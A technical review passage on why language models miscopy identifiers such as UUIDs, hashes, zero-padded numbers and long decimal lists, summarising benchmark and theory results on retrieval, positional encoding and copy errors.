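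A fixed-memory model retrieves text more reliably when the search key comes before the text. When Jelassi and colleagues put the key after the text, Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on texts longer than those in training. With the key first, both models retrieved the right tokens at every length tested. They could keep the key in memory and ignore everything except the match. A request such as "find the number of John Powell" should therefore work better above the phone book than below it.

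Several recent models combine the two designs, as Jelassi and colleagues proposed. These hybrids use mostly fixed-memory layers, with some layers of ordinary softmax attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) tests four hybrids from two model families on a dictionary of eight key-value pairs, with prompts such as "What is the value of mango?" All four gave the right value at least 99 per cent of the time. In a closer study of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, the ability to retrieve appeared abruptly once a particular softmax layer was kept, whereas general knowledge grew gradually with depth.

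A hybrid therefore avoids the memory bound, because its softmax layers still hold keys and values for every token. The other limits apply to those layers as they do in any transformer. The test is easy, with few keys, all distinct, and values of one token each, so it does not show how well hybrids copy one UUID from among a thousand similar ones.

### Finding one identifier among many

Several benchmarks test this kind of retrieval, following a pattern set by *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Its prompt contains a JSON object in which every key and every value is a different random UUID, and the model has to return the value for a given key. The paper varied the prompt's length by adding or removing pairs. Unlike in most long-context tests, the model can't use meaning to find the answer, and the answer is a full identifier.

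Early long-context models were unreliable at such tasks. *RULER* (2024) tested 17 models, all advertised as handling at least 32,000 tokens. Nearly all scored almost perfectly on the needle-in-a-haystack test, which requires finding one fact in a long irrelevant text. On the benchmark's 13 harder tasks, which included finding several facts at once, only half still scored satisfactorily at 32,000 tokens. *HELMET* (2024) extended retrieval from JSON objects to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with the most recent text. At long lengths, many did better with items in the middle than with those at the very beginning.

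These results come from models at least two years old, and no UUID retrieval scores seem to have been published for the leading models of 2026. *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) keeps the UUID task but replaces the hyphens with other symbols such as "&". This set-up could show whether an identifier's format affects retrieval, separately from the number of competing keys.

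*Screening Is Enough* (2026), the newest controlled comparison, tests small research models on prompts of 4,096 to 131,072 tokens. It introduces ABCDigits, a benchmark whose keys and values have no meaning. A 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on 4,096-token sequences became less and less accurate as prompts grew beyond that length, even though the researchers rescaled its positional encoding for longer prompts. Multiscreen, an alternative architecture with about a fifth of the parameters, kept most of its accuracy.

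Multiscreen was also ahead at the training length, where all the positions were familiar. Yet it was worse at predicting ordinary text, so a model's general quality is a poor guide to how well it retrieves. Multiscreen made no errors at any length on the easier task of finding a single passkey in filler text, but that task has no competing keys, so a perfect score doesn't show whether a model can tell nearly identical keys apart. Results from a transformer trained on 4,096-token sequences also can't be generalized to commercial models, which train on far longer prompts.

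### The wrong record or the wrong character

Exact-match accuracy on these benchmarks combines two errors, choosing the wrong record and miscopying a character of the right one. If a model chooses correctly with probability p and copies without a mistake with probability q, its score is pq. For a UUID of 24 tokens, a score of 95 per cent could mean that the model copies perfectly but picks the wrong UUID one time in twenty, or that it always picks the right one but gets about one token in 470 wrong.

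Miscopying a UUID and copying another customer's UUID need different remedies and do different damage. A program can often catch a miscopied UUID by looking it up and finding no record, but a lookup won't reveal the other error because the UUID belongs to a real record.

The output usually shows which error occurred. If a wrong answer equals another value in the prompt, the model chose the wrong record. Two random version-4 UUIDs match at only about 2 of their 30 fully random digits, so an answer that matches the right value at 29 of them is a miscopy of that value. If an answer starts as the right value and ends as another, the model switched records partway through, as expected of an attention head when the prompt contains a nearly identical value. The comparison should allow for dropped and added digits. Nearly identical values also make errors harder to classify, because changing one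 digit of the right value may produce another value in the prompt.

A better test would measure choosing the right record and copying its value separately. Scoring only the first token of each answer measures the choice of record, provided the values begin with different tokens. Supplying the first few tokens of the right value and scoring the rest measures copying. The single-token values in *Who Asks, Who Answers* mostly test the choice of record, while the phone-book test combines both kinds of error in one score.

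### Sporadic errors with a single bit

A model can fail to retrieve even a single bit. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained models on strings of instructions to write (w), ignore (i) or read (r) a bit. After each r, the model has to produce the bit that followed the most recent w. In "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0", that bit is the first 0.

The main model was a transformer with six layers and 19 million parameters. The training strings had 512 symbols, and 80 per cent of their instructions were "ignore". On new strings of this kind, transformers could appear to have learned the task perfectly. Liu and colleagues then tested them on strings where 98 per cent of the instructions were "ignore", so that the last write was often far away, and on others where only 10 per cent were, so that writes were frequent. The models made errors on both,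 and the number of errors varied widely between training runs and even between points in the same run.

A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth of the examples made no errors in any of 100 runs. This is the opposite of the result for copying long strings, because here the model only has to remember one bit. An LSTM's fixed memory can easily hold that bit, replace it at each write and ignore everything else. A transformer keeps all the old bits and has to find the latest one again at every read.

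Part of the problem is that attention spreads across too many positions. When a string has few writes, some attention goes to hundreds of irrelevant positions instead of the one relevant one. But the transformers also failed when the last write was only a few symbols back, where length can't be the cause. When Liu and colleagues trained models to concentrate their attention, the error rate fell to about a tenth of what it had been. Some of the remaining errors came from heads that attended very sharply to the wrong write.

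Across 10,625 transformers, no change to the architecture or training method eliminated the errors. Including the rare kinds of string in the training data worked best. Of 25 models trained that way, 6 made no errors in more than 300,000 test predictions. Language models with around 10 billion parameters also made occasional errors on a version of the task written in ordinary words, and they made more errors as the text grew longer.

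It is unclear how far this applies to identifiers. In the flip-flop task, the model must recall the latest of many writes, with only two possible values, so an attention head has almost no distinctive surrounding symbols to match, whereas a UUID provides plenty. The closest practical case is probably a prompt that gives several successive tracking numbers for one order and asks for the current one. The model has to identify the most recent number before copying it, and may accurately copy an outdated one.

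## Why repeated fragments break copying

Matching the last few tokens fails when those tokens occur at several places in the source. A model could avoid the problem by keeping track of its place in the source. Wen and colleagues treat these as two different algorithms: context-based copying, which finds the last few copied tokens in the source and takes the token that follows them, and position-based copying, which takes the token at the next position regardless of the tokens around it.

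On a random string, both methods give the same answer. If the source is 7 2 9 4 1 8 0 5 and the model has copied 7 2 9 4, the context-based method finds the 4 and takes the 1 after it. The position-based method counts four copied tokens and takes the fifth, which is the same 1.

Position-based and context-based copying can give different results on a repetitive string. Suppose the source is 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 2 and the model has copied everything except the final 2. The position-based method correctly copies the twelfth token. The context-based method searches the source for the last three tokens copied, 1 0 0, and finds them three times, followed twice by a 1 and once by the 2. Matching a few more tokens doesn't help, because even the last eight occur twice.

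Counting is awkward for a transformer because the distance to count back depends on the length of the source. In the prompts that Wen and colleagues analyse, b marker tokens separate a source of n tokens from the copy, so at every step the next token to copy is n + b − 1 places back. With three markers, that is 14 places for a 12-token source and 502 places for a 500-token one. Rotary positional encoding makes it easy for a head to attend a fixed distance back, but here the model must first work out the length of the source, which matching does not require.

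Wen and colleagues conjecture that trained models use a mixture of the two methods. If so, copying should get worse as strings get longer or more repetitive.

### Copying strings longer than those in training

A model that has learned a general rule for copying should be able to copy strings longer than any it saw in training, an ability called length generalisation. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of which tasks transformers can generalise to longer inputs. For copying, the theory predicts that they will succeed when no token occurs twice in the source and fail when tokens can repeat.

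The theory translates tasks into programs in a small language. A program can count how many earlier tokens meet a condition and look a fixed distance back, but it can't compare arbitrary positions. If a task has such a program, a transformer that learns the task from short inputs will also solve longer ones, at least under an idealised model of training.

A very short program can copy a string whose tokens are all unique. It does the same thing as an induction head, and the program does not change with the length of the source.

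Huang and colleagues prove that no such program exists for copying with repeats. Imagine that Alice sees the first half of the input and Bob sees the second half. If a task has a program in this language, they can find the answer by exchanging a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. But if Alice has 1,000 random bits and Bob has to write them out, she must send him all 1,000. This argument doesn't apply to strings of unique tokens, because they can't be longer than the vocabulary.

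The theory behind this division is incomplete. In experiments, models tend to fail on longer inputs when a task has no program, but nobody has proved that they must. The guarantee of success also covers only transformers with absolute positional encodings or none, whereas most current models use rotary encodings. When Veitsman and colleagues trained small rotary models to copy up to 50 unique tokens, the models didn't copy longer strings perfectly. Rotary models that had learned only to find the next token did generalise, and running them repeatedly produced correct copies. A rotary transformer can therefore represent the general rule, but it doesn't always learn that rule from training on whole copies.

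Real identifiers fall between the two cases, since a hash repeats its digits but seldom repeats a long run of them. A program that can look back a fixed distance could match five tokens instead of one, so the positive result should extend to any source in which no run of five tokens occurs twice. Whether an identifier can be copied therefore depends on repeated fragments rather than repeated characters.

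### Where copies of nonsense text go wrong

The Llama and Qwen models that Veitsman and colleagues tested copied strings of up to 50 characters almost perfectly, even when the strings contained repeats. To find errors, the researchers moved to about 500 tokens of lorem ipsum, a mock-Latin filler text. They generated 1,500 paragraphs, shuffled the words within sentences, and repeated some words and whole sentences. Each paragraph had only about 72 to 75 different tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

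In a check that used the same prompts with 500-token passages from research papers published in April 2025, even the smallest models copied every passage without a mistake. Neither the length nor the instructions can therefore explain the errors in copying the mock Latin.

The researchers aligned each copy with its source and marked every point where correct copying turned into an error. Almost all of them fell on ambiguous tokens. In one example, the source ended with "dolorem tempora magnam" and a full stop. Instead of the full stop, the model wrote "velit", which had followed "magnam" earlier in the paragraph. It then repeated the closing phrase before stopping.

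Context matching predicts this, but the contrast is less sharp than it looks, because about 45 per cent of the distinct tokens in a paragraph were ambiguous. A token has to occur at least twice to be ambiguous, so these tokens probably made up an even larger share of the text, and many errors would have begun on them by chance. Still, chance doesn't easily explain why almost none began elsewhere. The researchers analysed only copies of roughly the right length and didn't report how many were perfect, so the experiment doesn't show how common errors are.

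### Commit hashes and doubled lengths

Veitsman and colleagues also tested copying with identifiers. They used Git, a program that tracks changes to code and labels each saved change, or commit, with a hash. Each line of their generated Git histories had a random seven-character hexadecimal hash and a short message built from a set of 12 verbs and 10 parts of a software system. The models had to list all the commits in a history, which numbered 10 to 25, in the order given or in reverse.

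The Llama 3 models reproduced the original order almost perfectly but did worse when reversing it. (The Qwen 2.5 models got at most 10 per cent right, even with five commits, so the researchers left them out.) In the reversed list, the model still had to copy each hash forwards. But at the end of each line, context matching points to the line below, while the task requires the line above. The drop probably comes from choosing the wrong line rather than miscopying hashes, although the accuracy figures don't distinguish between these errors.

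With 120 possible messages, a list of 25 commits will usually contain the same message twice, so the message alone doesn't determine which hash comes next. Since the Llama models still succeeded in the original order, they must have matched text from before the message or kept track of their place in the list.

Veitsman and colleagues tested length generalisation directly by fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to copy strings of up to 100 characters, then testing it on strings of 101 to 200. They shifted the position numbers at random during training so that GPT-2 also learned its vectors for the later positions. It still copied the longer strings perfectly when every character was unique, but it lost accuracy when characters repeated.

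The same division appeared when the model had to return a single token. GPT-2 learned to find what followed the first occurrence of a character at any tested length, but not what followed the last occurrence, which is essentially the flip-flop task. These results fit the theory closely, but they come from one old model with the kind of positional encoding that the theory covers best. Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether the limit matters for models already trained on prompts far longer than most strings people need to copy.

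### Binary strings and periodic lists

Wen and colleagues tested five commercial models for copy errors in June 2026 and reported the results in a preprint that July. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of the five is still its developer's newest model. The test strings were deliberately repetitive and well within the models' context limits.

To build one kind of string, the researchers started with a single bit and repeatedly wrote the string twice with a random bit in between, so 0 might become 0 1 0, then 0 1 0 0 0 1 0. The strings were 128 to 4,095 bits long, with 50 in each of five length ranges. The researchers wrote the bits as 0 and 1 for some models and 000 and 111 for others, so that each model's tokenizer would turn every bit into one token. This rules out digit chunking as the cause of any errors.

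Another kind of string consisted of the letters a and b, separated by spaces, with 95 per cent of them a. Such a string is extremely hard to copy by context matching because, in a string of 1,000 letters, the last five copied letters would match about 600 other places on average. The last five digits would match about 31 other places in a string of 1,000 random bits, and 0.001 in a string of 1,000 random hexadecimal digits.

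All five models became less accurate as the strings got longer, and their accuracy often fell well below 50 per cent. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on strings of a and b, but it still failed.

In the third, more practical task, the models had to rewrite 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements from an imaginary experiment, such as a triangular wave, as a Python list. Again they failed on a substantial share of the lists. But the values repeated exactly, in cycles of 2 to 10, so a model that matched one full cycle would always choose the right next value and could fail only by stopping too early or too late. The task therefore mostly tests whether a model can count. Real measurements should be easier to copy because noise keeps them from repeating exactly.

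To separate repetition from length, the researchers fixed the length at 1,000 letters. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 letters and then flipped each letter with a probability between 2 and 30 per cent. At every block length, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus all became less accurate as more of the blocks stayed intact.

The more repetitive strings also contained less information. Randomly flipping 2 per cent of 1,000 letters adds about 141 bits, while flipping 25 per cent adds about 811. The models did worse on the strings with less information, so the amount of information in a string is a poor guide to how hard it is to copy.

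Wen and colleagues ran Gemini with little reasoning, and DeepSeek and Qwen with none. A model that first worked out how many items it had to write might do better, especially on the periodic lists.

### What two layers could do and what training finds

The failures could mean that transformers can't copy by position at all. Wen and colleagues prove this for a single layer whose positional encoding depends only on the distance between tokens, as rotary encoding does. Such a one-layer transformer can't copy all binary strings of up to five bits. It can attend a fixed distance back, but the right distance changes with the length of the string.

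Two layers are enough. One layer can work out where each token stands relative to the markers, and the next can use this to find the matching place in the source. If ρ is an upper limit on the overall size of the network's weights, Wen and colleagues show that a suitable network can copy every binary string up to a length on the order of

ρ² / log ρ.

The proof uses hand-picked weights and rotary frequencies, so it shows only that a solution exists. Large models have far more than two layers, so if they can't copy by position, the cause must be the weights they learn in training.

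How well small models copy depends heavily on their training data. Wen and colleagues trained transformers on random strings of up to 100 bits. These models copied other random strings perfectly but did badly on lopsided strings, which had many more of one symbol than the other. This suggests that they had learned to match contexts. Training on lopsided strings made them nearly perfect on every kind of string within the training lengths, but they still failed on longer strings with all four standard ways of handling position that the researchers tried.

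The attention maps of a small two-layer rotary model suggest that it copies using a mixture of counting and context matching. On one 100-bit string that the model miscopied, the first layer attended to the markers around the source, which would help it count, and to tokens a fixed distance away, as expected of context matching. The second layer attended to the correct source tokens but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. On strings longer than those in training, attention to the markers became patchy and then broke down.

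Wen and colleagues say this confirms their conjecture. That seems too strong, since they didn't disable either pattern to see how the errors changed. The map also comes from a tiny model. For commercial models, the main evidence for a mixture is that both length and repetition reduce accuracy.

### Arranging text in rows and columns

If the trouble is that the distance to the right token changes with the length of the source, one remedy is to measure distance differently. Wen and colleagues propose 2D-RoPE, which gives every token a row number and a column number. Each line break starts a new row, as in this prompt:

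| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | Input | : | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 1 | Output | : | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After the model writes a token in the lower row, the next token to copy is always one row up and one column to the right. Half of each head's query and key components rotate with the row number and half with the column number, so a head can attend to that position directly, and one layer is now enough. A one-layer model trained on strings of up to 100 bits copied strings more than a thousand times longer without error.

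The researchers also pretrained language models on ordinary text and then fine-tuned them on lopsided binary strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of test strings that each model copied exactly.

| Model | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B parameters, rotary | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.4B parameters, 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |
| 730M parameters, longer pretraining, rotary | 99.6 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
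| 730M parameters, longer pretraining, 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 15.8 |

The 2D-RoPE models in this table also scored slightly higher than the rotary ones on a set of common-sense tests (46.8 against 45.9 per cent at the larger size), so the change didn't noticeably harm their general ability. Comparing the 2D-RoPE models with the rotary ones is fairer than comparing them with GPT-5.5 and other commercial models, which had no special training on the task.

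The accuracy of 2D-RoPE still falls with length and is sensitive to training details. For a smaller model with 350 million parameters, changing only the fine-tuning learning rate raised accuracy at 4K from 14.8 to 81.8 per cent. The method also relies on line breaks. When Wen and colleagues put an asterisk between the source and the copy instead, 2D-RoPE lost most of its advantage. A variant that learns where rows begin still generalised, but Wen and colleagues have not yet tried it in large-scale pretraining.

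In a real prompt, an order number may start at column 37 of a customer's message and at column 12 of a database query, and the columns will be different next time. Because the shift between source and copy varies, the model has to work it out for each copy, much as it does with ordinary rotary encoding. 2D-RoPE should therefore help most with data that start at the same place on each line.

### Long runs of one letter

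In an October 2026 preprint, Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lower-case letters. Some strings were random, some consisted of runs of the same letter averaging 101 letters each, and some repeated a single letter throughout. Newer models have since replaced some of these.

The models copied random letters almost perfectly and often failed on the other two kinds, although 50 trials per length and condition are too few to show how rare errors on random letters are. In a string made only of b's, the next letter is always b, so a model can fail only by stopping in the wrong place. On strings of 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote far too many, sometimes stopped early and sometimes returned nothing. Across all lengths, it gave an empty answer in 69 of 250 trials with identical letters and in none with random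 letters.

Tokenization shortens runs of repeated characters but doesn't remove them. Guo and colleagues note that one of OpenAI's tokenizers turns 300 b's into 75 copies of the token bbbb. To copy the string, the model has to write exactly 75 identical tokens, and one extra token adds four letters.

### When one more letter changes nothing

Barbero and colleagues had already shown that rounding can hide a difference between two long runs. Guo and colleagues prove that in some models rounding makes correct copying impossible. Their argument starts from the sums inside the softmax. In the bf16 number format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a running total of ones never goes above 256.

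The theorem covers transformers that have no positional encoding, or only one that changes attention scores by an amount that becomes constant beyond some distance. In such a model, however wide its layers are, the running totals in every layer stop changing once a run of one letter is long enough. The model then computes the same scores after copying L − 1 letters as after copying all L. If it correctly writes the last letter, it will also write another letter where the end marker should be, and continue until it runs out of space.

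This resembles the overruns in commercial models but doesn't explain them. The theorem doesn't cover rotary encoding. It also assumes that the computer adds the terms from left to right and rounds after each one, whereas attention software often keeps such totals at higher precision. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the argument extends to other ways of adding. With 16-bit numbers, the proof guarantees only that the totals stop changing within 65,536 repeats per layer. Rounding can take effect much earlier, but the proof doesn't show that a model must fail at 300 letters.

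### Counting with remainders

Guo and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with five standard treatments of position, including rotary encoding, to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. Of the training strings, 80 per cent consisted of runs of varying length, 10 per cent were random and 10 per cent used a single letter, so repetition was common in training. The table gives exact-match accuracy at nearly 2,000 letters, averaged over three training runs, with the researchers' own design in the last row.

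| Positional encoding | Random letters | Runs averaging 101 letters | One letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.049 |
| Rotary (RoPE) | 0.972 | 0.809 | 0.257 |
| Penalty that grows with distance (ALiBi) | 0.997 | 0.927 | 0.122 |
| Some heads limited to a few recent tokens (Hard-ALiBi) | 1.000 | 0.215 | 0.056 |
| Sine waves added to the tokens (sinusoidal) | 0.969 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
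| Prime-period value rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Hard-ALiBi shows the strengths and limits of context matching most clearly. It resembles the windowed heads that Jelassi and colleagues used to match several tokens at once, and it copied random letters perfectly but failed on most strings with long runs of the same letter. The rotary figure for one letter is very uncertain because its standard deviation across the three runs, 0.367, was larger than the average.

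The design in the last row changes what a head returns rather than where it attends. In a run of identical letters, all the source tokens have the same value vector, so a head returns that vector however it divides its attention among them, and the result contains no information about position. Guo and colleagues therefore rotate the value vectors by an angle that depends on distance. When a head attends to the marker at the start of the source or the copy, the angle of the returned vector indicates how far away the marker is.

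Four heads in the first layer complete a full rotation every 5, 7, 11 and 13 tokens respectively, so together they record the remainders of the distance after division by those numbers. For the 100th letter, the remainders are 0, 2, 1 and 9. By the Chinese remainder theorem, no two distances below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 have the same four remainders. The second layer then attends to the next source position, whose remainders are 1, 3, 2 and 10. After the last letter, the same rule leads to the end-of-input marker, which lets the model stop at the right point.

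These two-layer models copied every test string of up to 2,000 letters correctly. Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, their average accuracy was at least 0.98 for all three kinds of string. At 5,008 letters, they copied only one random string in 288 and a quarter of those with long runs. Only a few positions at the start and end share their remainders at this length, but one wrong letter makes the whole copy incorrect. The sudden drop is good evidence that the models had learned to use the remainders. They still copied some strings of one repeated letter correctly, because confusing two positions doesn't matter when both hold the same letter.

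The comparison with the standard encodings isn't entirely even because the models differed in size and in the rule for ending training. The new design made little progress for about 40,000 training updates before it suddenly learned the task, whereas a standard model could enter its final phase of training after 12,500 updates without much improvement. Some of the standard models might have improved with more time. Guo and colleagues have tested their design only on copying, not on ordinary language.

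### Which identifiers are hard to copy

Ordinary hashes are easy to copy by context matching. A SHA-256 hash contains each of the sixteen possible digits about four times, but only about one hash in 600 contains the same run of five digits twice, so a head that matches five characters can nearly always find the right position. Veitsman and colleagues put hashes and DNA sequences in the same category, copying with repeats, and warn of errors in both. This is correct for hashes in the theory's terms, but it probably overstates the practical risk. The warning fits DNA much better, because DNA has only four letters and often repeats long stretches.

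A hash is harder to copy when the prompt contains many others. Among a thousand SHA-256 hashes, a run of five digits also appears elsewhere by chance about 6 per cent of the time, which would affect around four steps in copying one hash. Matching eight digits makes such coincidences negligible again.

Zero-padded numbers are harder, even though they contain less information. The account number 00000000000000417203 begins with fourteen zeros. With one token per digit, the model has to write exactly fourteen identical tokens before the 4. Grouping from the left gives

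000|000|000|000|004|172|03,

which leaves four identical tokens to count. That should be easier, but a mistake would now drop or add three zeros at once. The number would keep its value, so the error would be easy to overlook, yet a database that stores account numbers as text would not find the record. Separators should help. In 00000000-0000-0000-0000-000000417203, the hyphens break up the zeros, and a model that knows the UUID format also knows how many digits belong in each group.

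Binary data can contain much longer runs, because files often include blocks of empty bytes. These blocks become rows of zeros in hexadecimal and rows of the letter A in base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. Such rows resemble the strings of identical letters on which the commercial models failed.

Lists of similar identifiers are hard to copy from because the entries share most of their characters. Fifty invoice numbers from INV-2026-000401 to INV-2026-000450 all start with the same thirteen characters, so a model that matches only those has fifty places to continue from. Copying the whole list in order is easier than picking out one invoice number, because the end of the previous number shows which one comes next.

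## Copy errors in long lists, code and tool calls, and how to prevent them

A model usually copies an identifier as part of a larger task, such as filling in a form, writing a program or calling a tool. In these tasks, it can copy the wrong record or leave one out, as well as get a digit wrong.

### Kinds of copy error

| Error | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong character | 3b9e06d1 | 3b9e86d1 |
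| Dropped or doubled fragment | 4155550132 | 415550132 |
| Swap with a near twin | INV-2026-000417 | INV-2026-000427, also in the prompt |
| Skipped item | 17.204, 88.961, 30.557 | 17.204, 30.557 |
| Early stop | 17.204, 88.961, 30.557 | 17.204, 88.961 |
| Replacement by a familiar string | 12345687 | 12345678 |

A program can catch a dropped digit by checking the length, but an invoice number swapped for another real one passes both this check and a lookup. If the model skips an item or stops early, every value in the output is still correct, so the program has to count the values to detect that any are missing.

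The output doesn't always show what caused an error. The error in the last row of the table could also be a swap of neighbouring digits. Context-based copying can skip an item if two items end alike. In the list 88.961, 30.961, 52.118, a model that has just written 88.961 may continue with 52.118 if it matches only the last three digits and the comma.

In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models reproduce contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, code and random strings shaped like OpenSSH keys. In most errors, the model either wrote a wrong token partway through or continued copying past the end of the requested passage.

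They also measured logit margins in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Correctly copied tokens usually scored much higher than the next-best token. When the model wrote a wrong token, the right one typically scored only slightly lower. When the model copied too far, the next source token scored only slightly higher than the token that should have ended the copy. A small change to the scores might therefore prevent many of these errors.

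### The pull of familiar strings

In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models favour likely text even when a task has only one correct answer. They had GPT-4 and other models decode sentences written in a simple letter cipher. In one sentence, people's names were "chanted" for security reasons, but GPT-4 wrote "changed". When a likely word had been replaced with an unlikely one in this way, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the likelier sentence more often than the correct one.

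Another of their tasks, reversing a list of words, is closer to copying because every word of the answer is in the prompt. GPT-4 did this correctly 97 per cent of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53 per cent when it was an unlikely one. Similarly, when models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often peaked at multiples of ten, which are common in text.

The explanation uses Bayes' rule:

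P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

In a copying task, only one output fits the source, so fit alone should determine the output. But a network's estimate of the fit is never perfectly sharp, so the general likelihood of the output also has some influence. The two influences add in the logits. Suppose the source gives the correct digit a lead of 9.2 over a wrong one, but familiarity adds 5 to the wrong digit's logit. The lead shrinks to 4.2, and the chance of an error under sampled decoding rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 100. If the lead from the source is below 5, greedy decoding also picks the wrong digit.

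A new UUID doesn't resemble any well-known string, so this effect should hardly matter for it. The strings at risk are those that do, such as a key that differs by one character from a sample in the documentation, or 3.14159256, which is pi with two digits swapped. No study seems to have measured the effect on copied identifiers. The nearest example from tool use is in Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, which reports that Claude needlessly added "2025" to its web searches, biasing the results. This is weak evidence about copying, because Claude added a familiar number rather than miscopying one.

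### Copying hundreds of decimals into code

*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimals such as 56745205.12641613782888039275. The models had to write Python code that assigned each number to its own variable. In one of the two batches of runs, the code also had to add up the numbers, and the prompt forbade lists and arrays. Each model made 100 attempts per length in each batch.

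| Decimals in the list | Perfect runs | Average share of decimals found | Runs with none of the decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 909 of 2,200 | 63.5% | not reported |
| 300 | 0 of 2,200 | 15.7% | 45.2% |
| 500 | 0 of 2,200 | 7.1% | 56.5% |

(The paper's results for individual models average 17.5 per cent at 300 decimals, not 15.7. It doesn't explain the difference.)

The averages hide large differences between models. At 100 decimals, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had perfect results in every run, and Llama 3.2, with only 3 billion parameters, did in 94.5 per cent of runs. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, had no perfect runs and reproduced an average of 36 per cent of the decimals.

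A run counted as perfect if every decimal appeared somewhere in the output. The validator ignored order and didn't check for extra or duplicate values. It also accepted a decimal with an extra digit in front, because the output still contained the correct string. The number of exact copies may therefore be lower than 909. The validator did count rounded or reformatted decimals as missing. Changing the order doesn't affect a sum, but in a table of sensor calibrations it could assign values to the wrong sensors.

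### Losing the place or running out of room

Haque and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to state tracking. They argue that as the output grows, a model becomes less reliable at tracking which numbers it has already written. They also suspected that some outputs hit a length limit, but couldn't confirm this because they didn't analyse the raw outputs.

Independent copying errors can't explain why gpt-oss-120b did so much worse on lists of 300 decimals than on lists of 100. It copied all 20,000 numbers correctly in its 200 runs at 100 decimals, so its error rate per number was probably below about 1 in 6,700. Even at that rate, about 96 per cent of its runs at 300 decimals should have been perfect, but none were.

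The best runs point to a limit on length. Converting the paper's percentages into counts gives:

| Model | Most decimals found, of 300 | Most decimals found, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 269 | 271 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 265 | 259 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 144 | 135 |
| Mistral Large | 62 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 61 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 56 | 60 |

For these six models, the maximum hardly changed when the list grew from 300 to 500 decimals. Models from three different developers all stopped at about 60, which is also suspicious.

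Differences in tokenization may explain this. The decimal quoted above takes 11 tokens when its digits are grouped in threes (three for the digits before the point, one for the point and seven for the rest) and 29 when each digit is a separate token. With a short variable name, an equals sign and a line break, a line of code takes roughly 16 tokens for Llama 3.3, which groups digits, and 35 for Mistral Large, which doesn't. The 144 lines from Llama 3.3 then come to about 2,300 tokens and the 61 from Mistral Large to about 2,100, so the totals are close even though Llama copied more than twice as many decimals. The gpt-oss models wrote about twice as many tokens, which would fit a higher limit for those two.

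A limit of this size would also explain the results at 100 decimals. A complete copy takes about 1,600 tokens when digits are grouped in threes and about 3,500 when each digit is a separate token. The five models with any perfect runs all use groups of three. They are the two gpt-oss models, two Llama 3 models and the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which is a retrained Llama 3. The other six, which had no perfect runs, belong to families that use single-digit tokens. These six may have reached the limit before finishing the copy, so the split is not strong evidence that digit chunking affects copying accuracy.

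The context window, which must hold both the prompt and the output, may also have been too small. The 500 decimals alone take 5,500 tokens if the tokenizer groups digits in threes and 14,500 if each digit is its own token, and the copy takes at least as many more. If the software that ran the models cut the prompt to fit, part of the list never reached the models.

A single fixed output limit can't have applied to every run, because Code Llama, another single-digit model, once reproduced 238 of 300 decimals, which would take over 8,000 tokens. Other runs contained none of the decimals. Neither an output limit nor losing the place partway through explains these, because even the first number was missing. The model might have written placeholder code, rounded the values or refused the task. In gpt-oss-20b, such runs were more common at 300 decimals (25 per cent) than at 500 (6.5 per cent).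 If they were caused by state tracking getting harder as lists grew, they would be more common at 500.

The experiment shows that developers can't assume a model will reproduce a long list in full. It is poor evidence about how accurately models copy digits. The one model with perfect results at 100 decimals copied more than half a million digits without a detected error.

### Replacing UUIDs with small integers

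Hale also tested whether models do better if a program replaces each UUID with a small integer and restores the UUIDs afterwards. The article was not peer-reviewed and appeared on the blog of Boundary, a company that develops a toolkit for such programs and was considering automating this replacement.

Claude Haiku received 200 items, each labelled with one of 100 class IDs. It had to list every class once, with the number and names of its items. Hale counted misspelled IDs, missing IDs and incorrect item counts as errors and ran each version twice.

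| IDs in the prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UUIDs | 29 | 68 | 48.5 |
| Integers from the start | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| UUIDs replaced by integers | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The difference is large, but each average comes from only two runs, and the two UUID runs gave very different results. The totals also combine copying errors with grouping and counting errors, and the article doesn't give separate figures for misspelled IDs. Some errors occurred even with integers, so at least some of the UUID errors probably weren't caused by miscopying.

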